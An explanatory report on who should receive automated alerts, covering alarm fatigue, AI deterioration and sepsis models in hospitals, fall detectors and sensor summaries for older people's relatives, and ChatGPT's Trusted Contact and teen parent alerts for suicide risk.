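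Answering alerts at the same rate that they turn out to be real would be a poor strategy for someone receiving fall alerts. Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 falls, but only 5% of its alerts are real. A person who answers 5% of alerts, chosen at random, would help in about 5 of the 100 falls. If a less sensitive detector caught only 60 falls but 60% of its alerts were real, the person would answer 60% of alerts and help in 36 falls. Nurses do better than random choice because they know the patient and can often tell from the alarm's sound how urgent it is.

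### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

One children's heart unit cut its alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day between 2014 and 2017. Staff updated the notification technology, changed the rules for when an alarm reached a nurse and silenced the bedside monitors. The share of nurses who said they could respond to alarms appropriately and quickly rose from 32% to 76%. Transfers to intensive care did not change, and they would probably have gone up if nurses were missing sick children. The improvement lasted at least another year.

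This is reassuring, but the unit had no comparison group, and a single unit sees few emergencies. If the quieter system had delayed help for one child in a thousand, the delay would probably not have appeared in the transfer figures. Most alarm-reduction projects have the same weakness.

Hospitals can cut alarms by delaying them briefly, which gives a short-lived change time to correct itself. Masabo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 15-second delay removed 70% of alarms, and combining the delay with a lower oxygen limit of 88% removed more than 85%. They recommend delays for the Nairobi unit, but its monitors already had a 15-second delay by default, so the gain there might be smaller.

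An alarm that stops by itself may still have been needed. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 94% of oxygen alarms were of the less urgent kind, and two-thirds of those stopped without anyone silencing them. The team could not tell from the monitor's log whether the baby had recovered alone or a nurse had turned up the oxygen, so they had to investigate before treating the alarms as needless. Home systems will have the same gap in their records. If a fall alert clears after two minutes, the person may have got up alone, or a neighbour may have come in and helped.

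Changing the settings for a few patients can also prevent many alarms. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* reports that between 9% and 25% of patients produce most of the alarms on hospital wards. Some patients need no monitor at all. Cleveland Clinic requires doctors to choose a reason from a standard list before they put a patient on continuous heart monitoring. Off-site staff watch the signals and contact the ward when they see a problem. The clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue saves lives* reports that these staff sent 410,534 notifications about 99,048 patients in 13 months, or about four per patient.

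Manufacturers have less reason than nurses to want fewer alarms. PSNet cites a 2016 commentary which found that developers were reluctant to remove alerts because they feared being sued if a patient was harmed without one. It is much easier to show in court that an alert was missing than that a nurse came late because of 80 needless alarms earlier in the shift.

### When AI alerts have helped patients

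Ordinary monitors sound an alarm when one measurement crosses a limit. Newer software combines many measurements to predict which patients will get worse, sometimes hours ahead, but better predictions have not reliably improved care.

The Advance Alert Monitor, which Kaiser Permanente uses in 21 Californian hospitals, is one of the more successful systems for alerting clinicians. Every hour it estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing unplanned intensive care within the next 12 hours, and it sends an alert when the risk reaches 8%. Ward staff do not see the score. A specially trained nurse working remotely reads the patient's record, then contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who has no regular patients. That nurse assesses the patient and calls the doctor, who may start treatment, arrange a move to intensive care or ask for a palliative care consultation.

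The threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. That is about 3 per 100 patient-days, the bottom of the range that Jang and colleagues treated as manageable. Keeping alerts this infrequent means the system misses about half of the patients who deteriorate.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold at 19 of these hospitals with and without the programme running. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% died with the programme and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for age, illness and changes over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84). Patients who never reached the threshold fared no worse, so the extra attention to others does not seem to have harmed them.

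The cause of the improvement is less clear. The hospitals joined in stages, mostly in an order that suited the teams installing the system. The study also found no clinically significant change in the treatments patients received, which is puzzling if the alerts saved lives by prompting treatment. Escobar accepts that a wider change in hospital culture could be responsible. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits new working routines and close cooperation among staff as well as the software.

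Other hospitals have sent automated alerts with less success. Escobar describes a randomised trial in which alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. In another hospital system, nurses largely ignored an automated version of a standard risk score because it produced too many alerts, and outcomes did not improve.

CONCERN, a system developed by a team led from Columbia University, converts patterns in nurses' behavior into an hourly risk score. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes than the rules require. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes the system as making nurses' instincts visible to the whole care team. Doctors and nurses see a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that appears when they log in, with no sound or pop-up.

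Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to have the icon or not. Patients died in 181 of 33,024 hospital stays (0.55%) with the icon, compared with 265 of 27,869 (0.95%) without it. NEJM Journal Watch calculates that this is one death prevented for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter with the icon, averaging 6.6 days compared with 7.2. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more likely, which the researchers attribute to staff acting sooner.

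The way the trial counted deaths may exaggerate the benefit. Its main analysis followed each patient only until their first serious event, so someone who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later would not be among the 181. The icon made such moves more common. The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any serious event. If the icon led doctors to discuss such orders with more dying patients, the trial would have counted fewer deaths in the icon group. Even so, random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparisons at Kaiser Permanente.

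### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis alert from Epic, a large American maker of health-record software, before outsiders had tested it properly. When researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and flagged 18% of all stays. Epic's own figures had been much better. One of the researchers explained in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which don't show precisely when a patient became ill.

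Timing was a serious problem in a second test of 145,885 stays elsewhere. An alert appeared at some point in 41% of the stays with sepsis, but sensitivity fell to 14.7% when the researchers counted only alerts within a six-hour window. The median warning time was zero minutes, so for about half of the patients the alert came no earlier than the sepsis itself, when staff may already have started treatment.

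Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital trains this version on its own patients, and it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. It ranks patients much better than the first version, as measured by the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. The second scored between 0.82 and 0.92 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 stays at four health systems.

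That study still found a low positive predictive value, a high alert burden and large differences between hospitals. It recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts. A model with a high AUC can still produce many false alerts, because AUC does not depend on how rare sepsis is. Many evaluations also use only each patient's highest score during the stay, whereas staff must deal with alerts as they arrive.

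### The Korean cardiac-arrest alerts

In the Korean trial of cardiac-arrest alerts, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, cardiac arrests were about half as common when staff acted on an alert within a day. But patients were grouped by whether staff responded, which makes it hard to tell how much responding helped. The rapid-response team worked only from 7 am to 6 pm on weekdays, and many of the patients who got no response came in when fewer staff were available. They were also older and sicker on admission.

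Speed of decline could distort the comparison further, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert had less time to be reassessed than one who stayed stable. There were only 46 cardiac arrests, and some of the authors work for VUNO, which makes the software. A randomised trial across several hospitals is under way and should give a clearer answer.

Companies that sell home monitors could make the same mistake. Suppose a company reports that older people do better when relatives respond quickly to its alerts. Those people may do better because their relatives live nearby and visit often, and they might have done just as well without the monitor.

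### What applies to a relative at home

A relative gets far fewer alerts than a nurse but also far less practice at recognising real emergencies. In the earlier example of 1,000 homes with 20 false alerts and about one real one each day, a relative responsible for one home would get a false alert every 50 days and a real one about once every three years. The first 20 or so alerts might all be false. Staff at a monitoring centre covering all 1,000 homes would see a real emergency almost daily and could learn what one looks like.

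It is hard to say whether one false alert every seven weeks would cause alarm fatigue. The Philadelphia nurses slowed down after 30 or more alarms in two hours, a rate at least 18,000 times higher. But the laboratory experiments suggest that reliability matters as well as quantity, and a relative who has never received a real alert has little reason to trust the next one. Unlike a nurse, who goes off shift, a relative may also be on call every night for years.

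The strongest case for human review comes from Kaiser Permanente, where remote nurses read the patient's record before anyone interrupts the ward. Escobar notes that this is affordable partly because 21 hospitals share the cost, and that it may not be feasible for many others. A company with thousands of customers could also spread the cost, but its reviewers would have much less information than a nurse with a full medical record. They would also need someone nearby to send, whereas Kaiser Permanente already had a rapid-response nurse in the building.

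Nurses can safely ignore many alarms because they can check quickly by looking through a window, and they know what the last few alarms turned out to be. A daughter who gets an alert at work has to ring her mother or drive over, so she needs more detail than the nurses in Philadelphia, whose phone messages gave only the room number and the word "monitor". A useful message would include what the sensor detected and when, and whether her mother had answered the system's question. The daughter may also know things that a reviewer does not, such as that her mother often sleeps in an armchair.

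Home monitors, like hospital monitors, will probably need individual settings. A sensor that sends an alert after four trips to the bathroom in a night will keep bothering the family of a man who usually makes five. In San Francisco, trained nurses left a badly chosen limit in place for six days, so a home system shouldn't rely on relatives to correct its settings. The system could suggest a new limit after several needless alerts of the same kind. But someone should first check that five trips is normal for him, because an infection can also cause frequent trips.

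CONCERN's silent icon would be harder to copy outside a hospital. It works there because nurses and doctors open the patient list throughout the day, whereas a relative might not open an app for a week. A silent notice could suit a gradual change, such as a parent walking a little less each month. A fall needs an alert that interrupts someone, and if only one relative receives it, that person may be asleep or on a plane.

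## Whom should a home monitor or wearable alert first?

A wrist-worn fall detector usually alerts the wearer first, then the emergency services, then relatives, so getting help does not depend on a relative being awake. Monitors that track meals, sleep or memory rarely detect emergencies. For those, the harder decision is how much to tell relatives about the user's daily life.

### What a fall or crash detector does

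After a hard fall, Apple's watch calls for help only if the wearer lies still for about a minute and then lets a 30-second countdown run out. A wearer who is moving can call for help or tap "I'm OK", but if they do neither, the watch keeps waiting and makes no call. The countdown alarm gets louder so that people nearby can hear it. During the call, the watch plays a recording that reports the fall and gives the location as map coordinates. It then repeats the recording more quietly so that the wearer can talk to the dispatcher. After the call, the watch sends emergency contacts a message with the location.

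The movement rule presumably prevents many needless calls, but it misses some people who need help. A man who breaks his hip and drags himself towards the phone is moving, and so is a woman who gets up dazed after hitting her head. Both would have to call for help themselves.

After a severe car crash, Apple's devices give the user 40 seconds to stop an emergency call, compared with about a minute and a half after a fall. They show an alert for 10 seconds, then count down for another 30 while the phone whoops, vibrates and flashes its light. If the call goes through, a recording tells the dispatcher that the user is not responding. An earlier version of Apple's instructions gave the countdown as 10 seconds, which left users only 20 seconds in total.

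Crash Detection is on by default. Fall Detection turns on automatically for people who have entered an age of 55 or over, so some wearers may first learn of it when the alarm sounds. Some emergency lines answer with a menu ("press 1 for...") that the watch cannot get through, but it still messages the wearer's emergency contacts.

Apple warns that the watch can't detect all falls and may mistake other hard impacts for falls, but its instructions don't include rates for either error. Reliable figures from daily life are scarce for other detectors too, because real falls are rare. The care-home trial described earlier recorded only one fall. The detector caught it, but so would a detector that misses half of all falls, half the time. To be 95% confident that a detector catches at least nine falls in ten, a company would need to see it catch 29 in a row. If each wearer has a serious fall about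 once every three years, as in the earlier example of 1,000 homes, that would take about 80 years of wear, which a trial with 100 people could collect in under ten months.

### What false automatic calls cost

In 2022–23, Crash Detection's first winter, dispatch centres near ski areas in Colorado and elsewhere received hundreds of automatic calls from skiers' phones and watches. The skiers had fallen or stopped sharply but needed no help, and many had not noticed the countdown under their winter clothes. Dispatchers had to listen to the recording and ring back, and if nobody answered they often asked ski patrollers to go and look. Apple adjusted the detection software that winter. The longer countdown should also help, although Apple doesn't explain the change in its instructions.

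A low rate of false calls can still cause trouble if the calls arrive in one place. At the false-call rate of Google's pulse detector, a million wearers would produce about 48,000 calls a year. At five minutes each, those calls would take dispatchers 4,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Hardly anyone would notice if the calls were spread over a large country. But if a few dozen reached one mountain county on a busy Saturday, they could delay the response to a real crash, and a company that tracks only its national average would miss the problem.

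Police have had the same problem with burglar alarms for decades. In the United States, well over nine in ten of the alarms they attend are false. One remedy is call-back verification, in which the alarm company rings the building and then a second number before it asks for police. Under a stricter rule, police respond only when a guard, a camera or a witness has confirmed a break-in. Salt Lake City adopted this rule in 2000, and its police attended about 90% fewer alarm calls.

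Call-back verification suits home monitors well. A monitoring centre can ring the resident, then a neighbour with a key, and call an ambulance if neither can rule out an emergency. The stricter rule is a poor fit because a person who lives alone has no witness. An unanswered call to a shop at night usually means that the staff have gone home, but an unanswered call after a hard fall makes an emergency more likely.

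Many American cities fine alarm owners for repeated false alarms. An older person who was fined would probably switch the detector off. Charging the manufacturer would make more sense, since it sets the alert threshold and now pays nothing for a dispatcher's time.

### Missed meals, wandering and memory loss

Wandering can be as urgent as a fall. Someone with dementia who leaves the house barefoot on a cold night may be in danger within minutes, and may not understand a question from a smart speaker. The monitor should first alert whoever can reach the door soonest. If that person can't find the wanderer, it should alert the police next.

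Missed meals are harder to interpret. For *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) visited older Americans on low incomes who felt their memory or thinking was getting worse. Many often skipped meals, ate when they felt like it and lived on tinned soup, frozen dinners and leftovers. An 86-year-old woman said she didn't eat at set times. In her home, an alert after every missed lunch would be accurate but nearly useless. A fall in how much she eats over several weeks would be more useful to a doctor, and there would be plenty of time to ask her about it first.

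Memory loss can be hard to judge even in person. One husband showed researchers his phone alarms, calendar and notes to prove he ran the household well, while his wife silently mouthed "no". She later said that he often missed essentials, and that she quietly dealt with them so that he could keep the role. She would learn little from a monitor that sent her a list of his mistakes, and sending the list to their children would undermine the role she was trying to protect.

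Monitors can also change how relatives behave. KFF Health News describes a man in an English study who had visited his father every weekend but came less often once his father wore a fall detector. Sensors don't replace what a son notices on a visit, such as pain or an empty fridge. But a niece in the same article used her uncle's motion sensors to see when he was in his favourite chair and would enjoy a phone call.

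### A daily summary for a son

Language models can now turn sensor data into a readable account of someone's day. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a relative receives one. They first showed sample summaries to 12 relatives of older people and to two older women. The relatives liked the summaries, and most wanted more detail. Neither woman saw anything in them to hide.

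The researchers then tried the system for three months with one family: an 81-year-old woman, who lived alone with her dog, and her son, who lived 20 minutes away. They fitted 33 sensors to her doors, rooms and appliances and gave her a smartwatch. A language model wrote a summary each day, and for most of the study a researcher checked it. The mother then had about an hour to delete sentences or block the whole summary. If she did nothing, it went to her son.

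She had said beforehand that she was happy to share everything, but once the summaries started, she complained that they made it look as if she did "absolutely nothing". When she and the researchers went through them, they found almost no factual errors. But nearly all the sensors were indoors, so the model had a lot of data about her kitchen and very little about her walks with the dog, and the summaries made it seem that she never went out.

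The researchers told the model to mention each time she left the flat, which helped. They also gave it her daily routine, but it then reported a nap on an afternoon she had spent at the doctor's, so they had to instruct it to indicate whether the sensors confirmed each part of the routine. A company selling such summaries to thousands of families will not have a researcher interviewing each mother every week or two.

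One summary reported that her heart rate had dropped to 54 beats a minute at 4 am, "significantly below" her average. She feared that passages like this would alarm her son, and she later deleted a sentence about a spike. He assumed that she had been asleep, and he wasn't concerned. But he noticed some low breathing readings that she had missed, and they discussed them.

The most important failure for anyone designing an alert came when the mother had a fever and couldn't stop coughing. Because she sat still, the summary described her as restful. Her son learned that she was ill from a message she added herself. If she had been too ill or too proud to write it, the summary would have reassured him on a day when he had reason to call her.

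She logged in on 96% of the days and her son on 90%, but she deleted only ten sentences, on three days. That may mean she had little to hide, or that editing was a chore, since she said she changed more when she had time. On four days she didn't log in, partly because some of the emails had gone to spam, and under the agreed default her son would have received those summaries anyway. With a fall detector, silence also counts as permission to tell someone, but there it is a sign of the emergency itself, whereas she sometimes just hadn't seen the email.

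One friendly, healthy pair can't show how common these problems are, and the son may have been unusually interested because he wanted to help the researchers. Li and colleagues consider such a pair among the least likely to have conflict. If a mother who gets on well with her son and needs no care still worries about how she comes across, a frailer parent with more at stake will probably worry more.

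### What older people hide from their children

Lee and colleagues interviewed ten older people, aged 64 to 86, three times each over about three weeks, together with someone who helped them. Many freely told neighbours about needs they hid from their adult children. The 86-year-old who ate at odd hours used a power wheelchair and a catheter. A neighbour came every morning to help her put on her trousers, and other friends stood in when the neighbour couldn't. She left her front door unlocked so they could get in, and she made sure her son didn't find out.

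She wanted to stay independent and to avoid burdening a man with a full-time job and three children. Many of the others feared having to move. They said there was no reason to leave as long as they could manage, so they avoided looking as if they couldn't. They cancelled appointments, put off baths and let clutter narrow the paths through their rooms. The researchers point out that this probably made a move more likely, because any fall might have left them unable to keep living at home.

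The sensors in the summary study would have exposed her arrangement within a week. A contact sensor on the front door and a motion sensor in the bedroom would show a visitor at the same time every morning, and the language model might well describe this as a pleasant routine. Her son would know even though no alert was sent, so a setting that controls only alerts gives her much less privacy than it seems to.

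Lee and colleagues suggest that software could act as an "early noticer" that would first send a small practical task to someone nearby, and later a short summary to family further away. For example, it could ask a neighbour to knock and see if the user needs anything from the shop, without mentioning missed meals. This fits how these people already arranged their care, telling each helper only what the task required. The first alert also goes to the person who can act soonest, like the neighbour with a key, who had the lowest threshold in the earlier example.

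The suggestion is untested. The study involved no sensors, none of the older people had a diagnosis of dementia, and only one of the ten helpers was a son or daughter, so the views of adult children are mostly missing. Some adult children would be hurt to learn that a neighbour knew more than they did, and they might have been glad to help.

### When the recipient is a paid carer

Companies often treat carers as convenient recipients of alerts because they are already in the house. Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026), in *We Are the Dirty Hands*, asked 24 professional carers what they thought of this. Eighteen worked in private homes and six were nursing assistants in care facilities. In workshops, the carers discussed an imagined system of sensors, a voice assistant and an app. In a short film about the system, it predicts that an older man is likely to fall, tells him to sit down and alerts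 his carer, who is doing the laundry.

The carers expected alerts to bring new duties and new blame. One had been held responsible when a heated toilet that nobody had taught her to use burned her client with water that was too hot. A home aide may have to handle a worrying alert alone, whereas a nursing assistant can pass it to a nurse. Green and colleagues therefore recommend that an alert state what the carer is expected to do and when to pass the problem on. An aide who receives an alert about a change in someone's breathing should not become responsible for diagnosing it.

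Monitors also watch carers. Some carers wanted cameras as proof, because families didn't believe them when they said a client had hit them or made racist remarks. Others feared that a family would see ten seconds of footage and misread it. One asked for a sign that lights up when relatives are watching. Another designed a system that, like a fall detector, would first alert the person it monitors. If a carer seemed to be neglecting a client, the carer would get a reminder before the family heard about it.

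When it came to their clients, several carers wanted much closer monitoring. One was pleased that sensors might catch a diabetic secretly eating a bar of chocolate. People seem to value a private warning more when they are the ones being watched. The carers were reacting to an imaginary product, and all 18 home aides were Pacific Islanders, so carers elsewhere may have different worries. Some of these carers feared most that the system would cut their hours, and a carer worried about losing work may not want to help a client keep the system working.

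Carers also notice when relatives are wrong about a client. A friend of the family told one aide that her client had Alzheimer's disease, so she prepared for that. The client actually had schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and reacted badly to the aide's care. A system that takes its settings from the family would have had the same error.

### Whom does the system work for?

An assistant that knows about a medical appointment may have to choose between the user and a relative. In *Dynamic Agent Affiliation*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a storyboard in which an AI agent goes with an older woman to her doctor, and her son later asks the agent about the visit. They drew 25 such scenes, covering money, driving, medication and other subjects, and discussed some of them with 18 healthy older adults and ten in the early stages of cognitive decline, along with the carers of those ten.

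Both groups expected the agent to work for the older person at first and gradually more for the carer as the person declined. Healthy participants wanted it to decide as they would. Those already in decline preferred it to decide as their carers would, and were willing to give up some privacy for safety and to reduce the carer's burden. People with children expected the children to take over, while those without were more willing to hand control to the agent itself.

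This seems to conflict with the secrets that Lee and colleagues found a year later, in a study by several of the same researchers. The participants were different, but a simpler explanation may be that it is easier to accept that your daughter will one day take charge than to tell her this morning that you need help getting dressed. If so, people may sincerely agree to a future handover and then resist each step of it. The storyboards also left open how anyone would know when to make the handover, and how the agent would tell the older person that it now answered to someone else.

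### Alerting the resident first

One possible rule is to alert only the resident unless she can't respond. Fall detectors already work roughly this way, and the rule is hard to improve on for emergencies. It works less well for a pattern of small events.

An 84-year-old woman might fall about once a month and hide it because she expects her son to start looking at care homes. Each time, the monitor asks if she is all right, and she truthfully says yes. No single fall justifies an alert, but if each has a 5% chance of causing a serious injury (an illustrative figure), she has a 46% chance of at least one such injury over a year.

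A monitor that follows this rule should count her falls and discuss the total with her. It could offer to tell a doctor or a physiotherapist, who can review her medicines and balance and has less reason than her son to bring up a care home. If she refuses, the monitor should respect her decision for as long as she understands the risk, but it should still call for help if she falls and doesn't answer. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision does not prove that they can't.

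The rule also partly protects a user from a controlling relative, since he learns nothing about her ordinary days. But if a smart speaker asks whether she is all right while he is in the room, she will probably say yes even if she isn't, so the monitor should ask again later, silently, on a screen only she can see. And if he set up her watch, he may have made himself her emergency contact, in which case an automatic call also sends him her location. She needs a private way to check and change her emergency contacts.

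### Telling relatives by default

Relatives have a reasonable claim to know more. They do much of the work of care, they lie awake worrying, and they sometimes spot what the older person has missed, as the son did with his mother's breathing. If the woman who hides her falls had a monitor that alerted relatives by default, her son would hear about her first fall and could fit a rail in the bathroom.

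That assumes she keeps wearing the watch. If it detects 95% of her falls when she has it on, but she leaves it in a drawer half the time to protect her secret, it will detect fewer than 48%. She would also have no automatic call if she fell without it and couldn't get up. In the Cambridge study of people over 90, worry about losing independence was one reason people didn't use their call alarms. Her son might know less than he would under a rule that promised her privacy.

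With an abusive or controlling relative, this default is dangerous. Door sensors would show him when she goes out and for how long, and a summary might mention her visitors. If he pushed her, the fall alert would go to him. Giving her an hour to delete sentences is little use if he can sit beside her while she does it. Li and colleagues' design would help here, perhaps by accident, because it hid deletions. The son realised he could not tell whether his mother had removed anything. A visible gap would invite questions, and an abusive relative might punish her for it.

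A company can't tell which families are like this, but it could avoid sending alerts to the buyer by default. It could also send alerts about repeated injuries to a clinician, as well as or instead of a relative. Some clinicians have a legal duty to report suspected elder abuse.

### Agreeing the rules in advance

The third approach is to agree on the rules with the older person while she can still decide, then change them as her capacity declines. An agreement for the woman who falls once a month might look like this.

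| What the monitor detects | Who hears first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A hard fall and no answer | Ambulance service and the neighbour with a key | Her son, once help is on the way |
| A fall, after which she says she is fine | Nobody else | Her doctor, after the third in three months |
| Eating much less for two weeks | She does | A friend she has chosen, who is asked only to visit |
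| Front door opens at 3 am, once she has begun to get lost | The neighbour | Police, if the neighbour can't find her |

She is more likely to accept the arrangement in the second row than a rule that the monitor alerts her son, because she has chosen who finds out and can guess what they will do. Her doctor would hear about the problem within three months, and she would still have a reason to wear the watch. The agreement won't work for a woman who refuses to let anyone know about any fall. While she has the capacity to make that decision, the monitor should follow it.

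Timing is the main difficulty. Families tend to buy monitors after a fright, when the person may no longer be able to agree to being monitored, like the mother in Congdon's report. In their review of dementia sensors, Kadem and colleagues rate wearables as best for the early stages and wall or room sensors as best for the advanced ones, because people with dementia forget or remove what they wear. A person therefore loses the easiest way to refuse, taking the device off, at about the time she can no longer refuse in words. The law may not protect her either, because KFF Health News notes that American states typically require consent for audio and video recordings, but the rules for activity data from sensors are unclear.

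Asking early is not enough either. The mother in the summary study approved sample summaries of her own week but objected only after her son began to receive them. A better agreement would start with a trial in which she alone gets the messages for a few weeks, and then her son gets them too for a few weeks, before a decision is made. A review every six months would then catch changes in her health and relationships.

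Someone also has to decide when the user's capacity has declined enough to change the alert rules. A clinician who has met her should assess whether she can still make the particular decision at issue, and a second person, whom she named in advance, should be able to object. The monitor shouldn't decide alone, because missed appointments and odd hours can have many causes. A controlling relative shouldn't decide either, because he could gain access to everything just by saying she is confused. Even when her capacity has declined, the rules can change only in part. For example, a woman who can no longer judge the risk of going out at night may still know that she doesn't want her son to hear about her catheter.

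The people in the table have to agree as well. A neighbour may be happy to knock on the door twice a year but not to be on call every night, and an aide who is expected to answer alerts should have training and paid hours for it. People who have no children or trusted neighbours would need a monitoring centre or a community nurse to fill those roles. Otherwise the only outsider to alert is the ambulance service, which can do little for someone who has stopped cooking.

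## Should software tell a friend, parent or school about suicide risk?

Software that looks for suicide risk depends on what people choose to write, whereas a fall detector works even if the wearer would rather nobody knew. An alert can bring help to one person, but others may stop writing about how bad things are if they expect someone else to find out.

### How ChatGPT's Trusted Contact works

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adults who use ChatGPT name one other adult for the company to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the contact receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. The feature stays off until they do, and either person can end the arrangement at any time.

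Automated systems then scan the user's conversations for signs of serious danger. If they find any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers decides whether to send the alert. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a short sample alert. It gives the user's name, says they discussed suicide in a way that may be serious, and explains that the contact can now reach out. It includes no part of the conversation. It also says that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe and should call emergency services if they fear immediate danger.

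The user is notified first, as with a fall alarm, but can't cancel the alert by saying "I'm fine", because the reviewers decide whether to send it. That makes sense for a risk that people often deny. A user who wants to keep the risk secret could still remove the contact during the review, which would presumably stop the message.

OpenAI says that reviewers see a conversation only if the user has had this warning. The rule is honest, but it means that people also get warnings about conversations that the reviewers then dismiss. If reviewers dismissed nine in ten, then for every message sent to someone else, ten users would learn that they had set off the system, and some might be more guarded next time.

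An hour's wait for review is too long for someone in immediate danger, and OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service. The wait matters less if a friend is going to call and ask how the user is doing. In that case the review is probably worth the delay, because the friend can't see the conversation and can't tell whether the user was in despair or writing fiction.

Reviewing every case would take a lot of people if the feature became popular. Each week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), or about 1.35 million people if the chatbot has 900 million users. If they all had a contact and each review took ten minutes, OpenAI would need about 1,300 reviewers on duty at all hours. If only 1% of them had a contact, it would need about 13.

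### Few users seem to know about it

NPR had trouble finding the feature in September. For *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter checked with an editor and several other users, and none had ever seen ChatGPT mention it. A producer then opened a new account and saw nothing about it during set-up. When the producer asked about it aloud, the chatbot suggested that the feature might belong to another app.

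OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode, and that in typed chats ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who seems to be in distress. By then it could be too late to help with that crisis, since the contact must first see and accept the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency.

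The company also told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Its announcement and help page don't include adoption figures either, or show how many alerts were false or how often reviewers finish within the hour.

Some people at risk want an option like this. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived an attempt. They wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they already belonged to support groups and were used to talking about suicide. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, expects people who have never told anyone to be more reluctant, because people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others.

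Sophie Rottenberg may have been in that position. She was 29 and had worked in public health policy when she died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious, sleeping badly and, later, depressed, but neither they, her therapist nor her best friend knew she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend found on Sophie's laptop that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. The chatbot had recommended a crisis line, but NPR could not establish whether she called it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that talking to the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people.

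Trusted Contact did not exist then, and nobody can know whether it would have helped her. The people around her would have learned something they had no other way to know. But she would first have had to name one of them, after months of choosing not to tell them.

### Alerts to parents

Teenagers don't choose the recipient in the same way. Since September 2025, a parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when ChatGPT's systems detect signs of acute distress. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026, when it launched a teen version of ChatGPT. It also tells parents when a teenager breaks its rules on violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026).

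In the best public test of these alerts, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of conversations on such subjects. Some of the chats lasted an hour, according to Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (2026). That is more than four days of typical use, since teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

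OpenAI disputes the result. According to a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), the company said alerts can take several hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended before alerts were active. Common Sense Media, the charity that runs the institute, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none of them produced a timely alert.

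Even if OpenAI is right, many parents will presumably link the accounts on the evening they first become worried, and they will assume that no alert means their child is safe. The app should at least tell them when the alerts start working. Repeating the test on accounts that have been linked for a week would settle most of the dispute.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives totals that don't imply a sensitivity of two in 450, since one conversation contains many prompts and needs only one alert. The test didn't measure false alerts, because the testers were trying to trigger alerts. The institute that ran the test gets some funding from companies whose products it tests, though it says they have no control over its findings.

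In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed real conversations between young people and Character.ai chatbots to parents and to experts with a background in developmental psychology. The experts thought explicit talk of suicide or self-harm justified alerting parents, but ordinary sadness or loneliness did not. They disagreed about a single passing mention of suicide or self-harm. One would report it, as a counsellor would, while another would first suggest a helpline and tell the parents only if it became a pattern.

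Many of the parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying as well as suicide, and one wanted to hear about "even the most minor conversation". A threshold that low would produce a lot of alerts about normal teenage life. One expert thought no teenager would willingly use a chatbot that logged every conversation for their parents.

Both parents and experts wanted alerts to explain the context and advise parents on what to say, without including a raw transcript. The main study had only 21 participants, including eight parents. A relevant degree was enough to count as an expert, and some of the experts were also parents. Young people supplied the conversations, but the researchers did not interview them about who should receive an alert.

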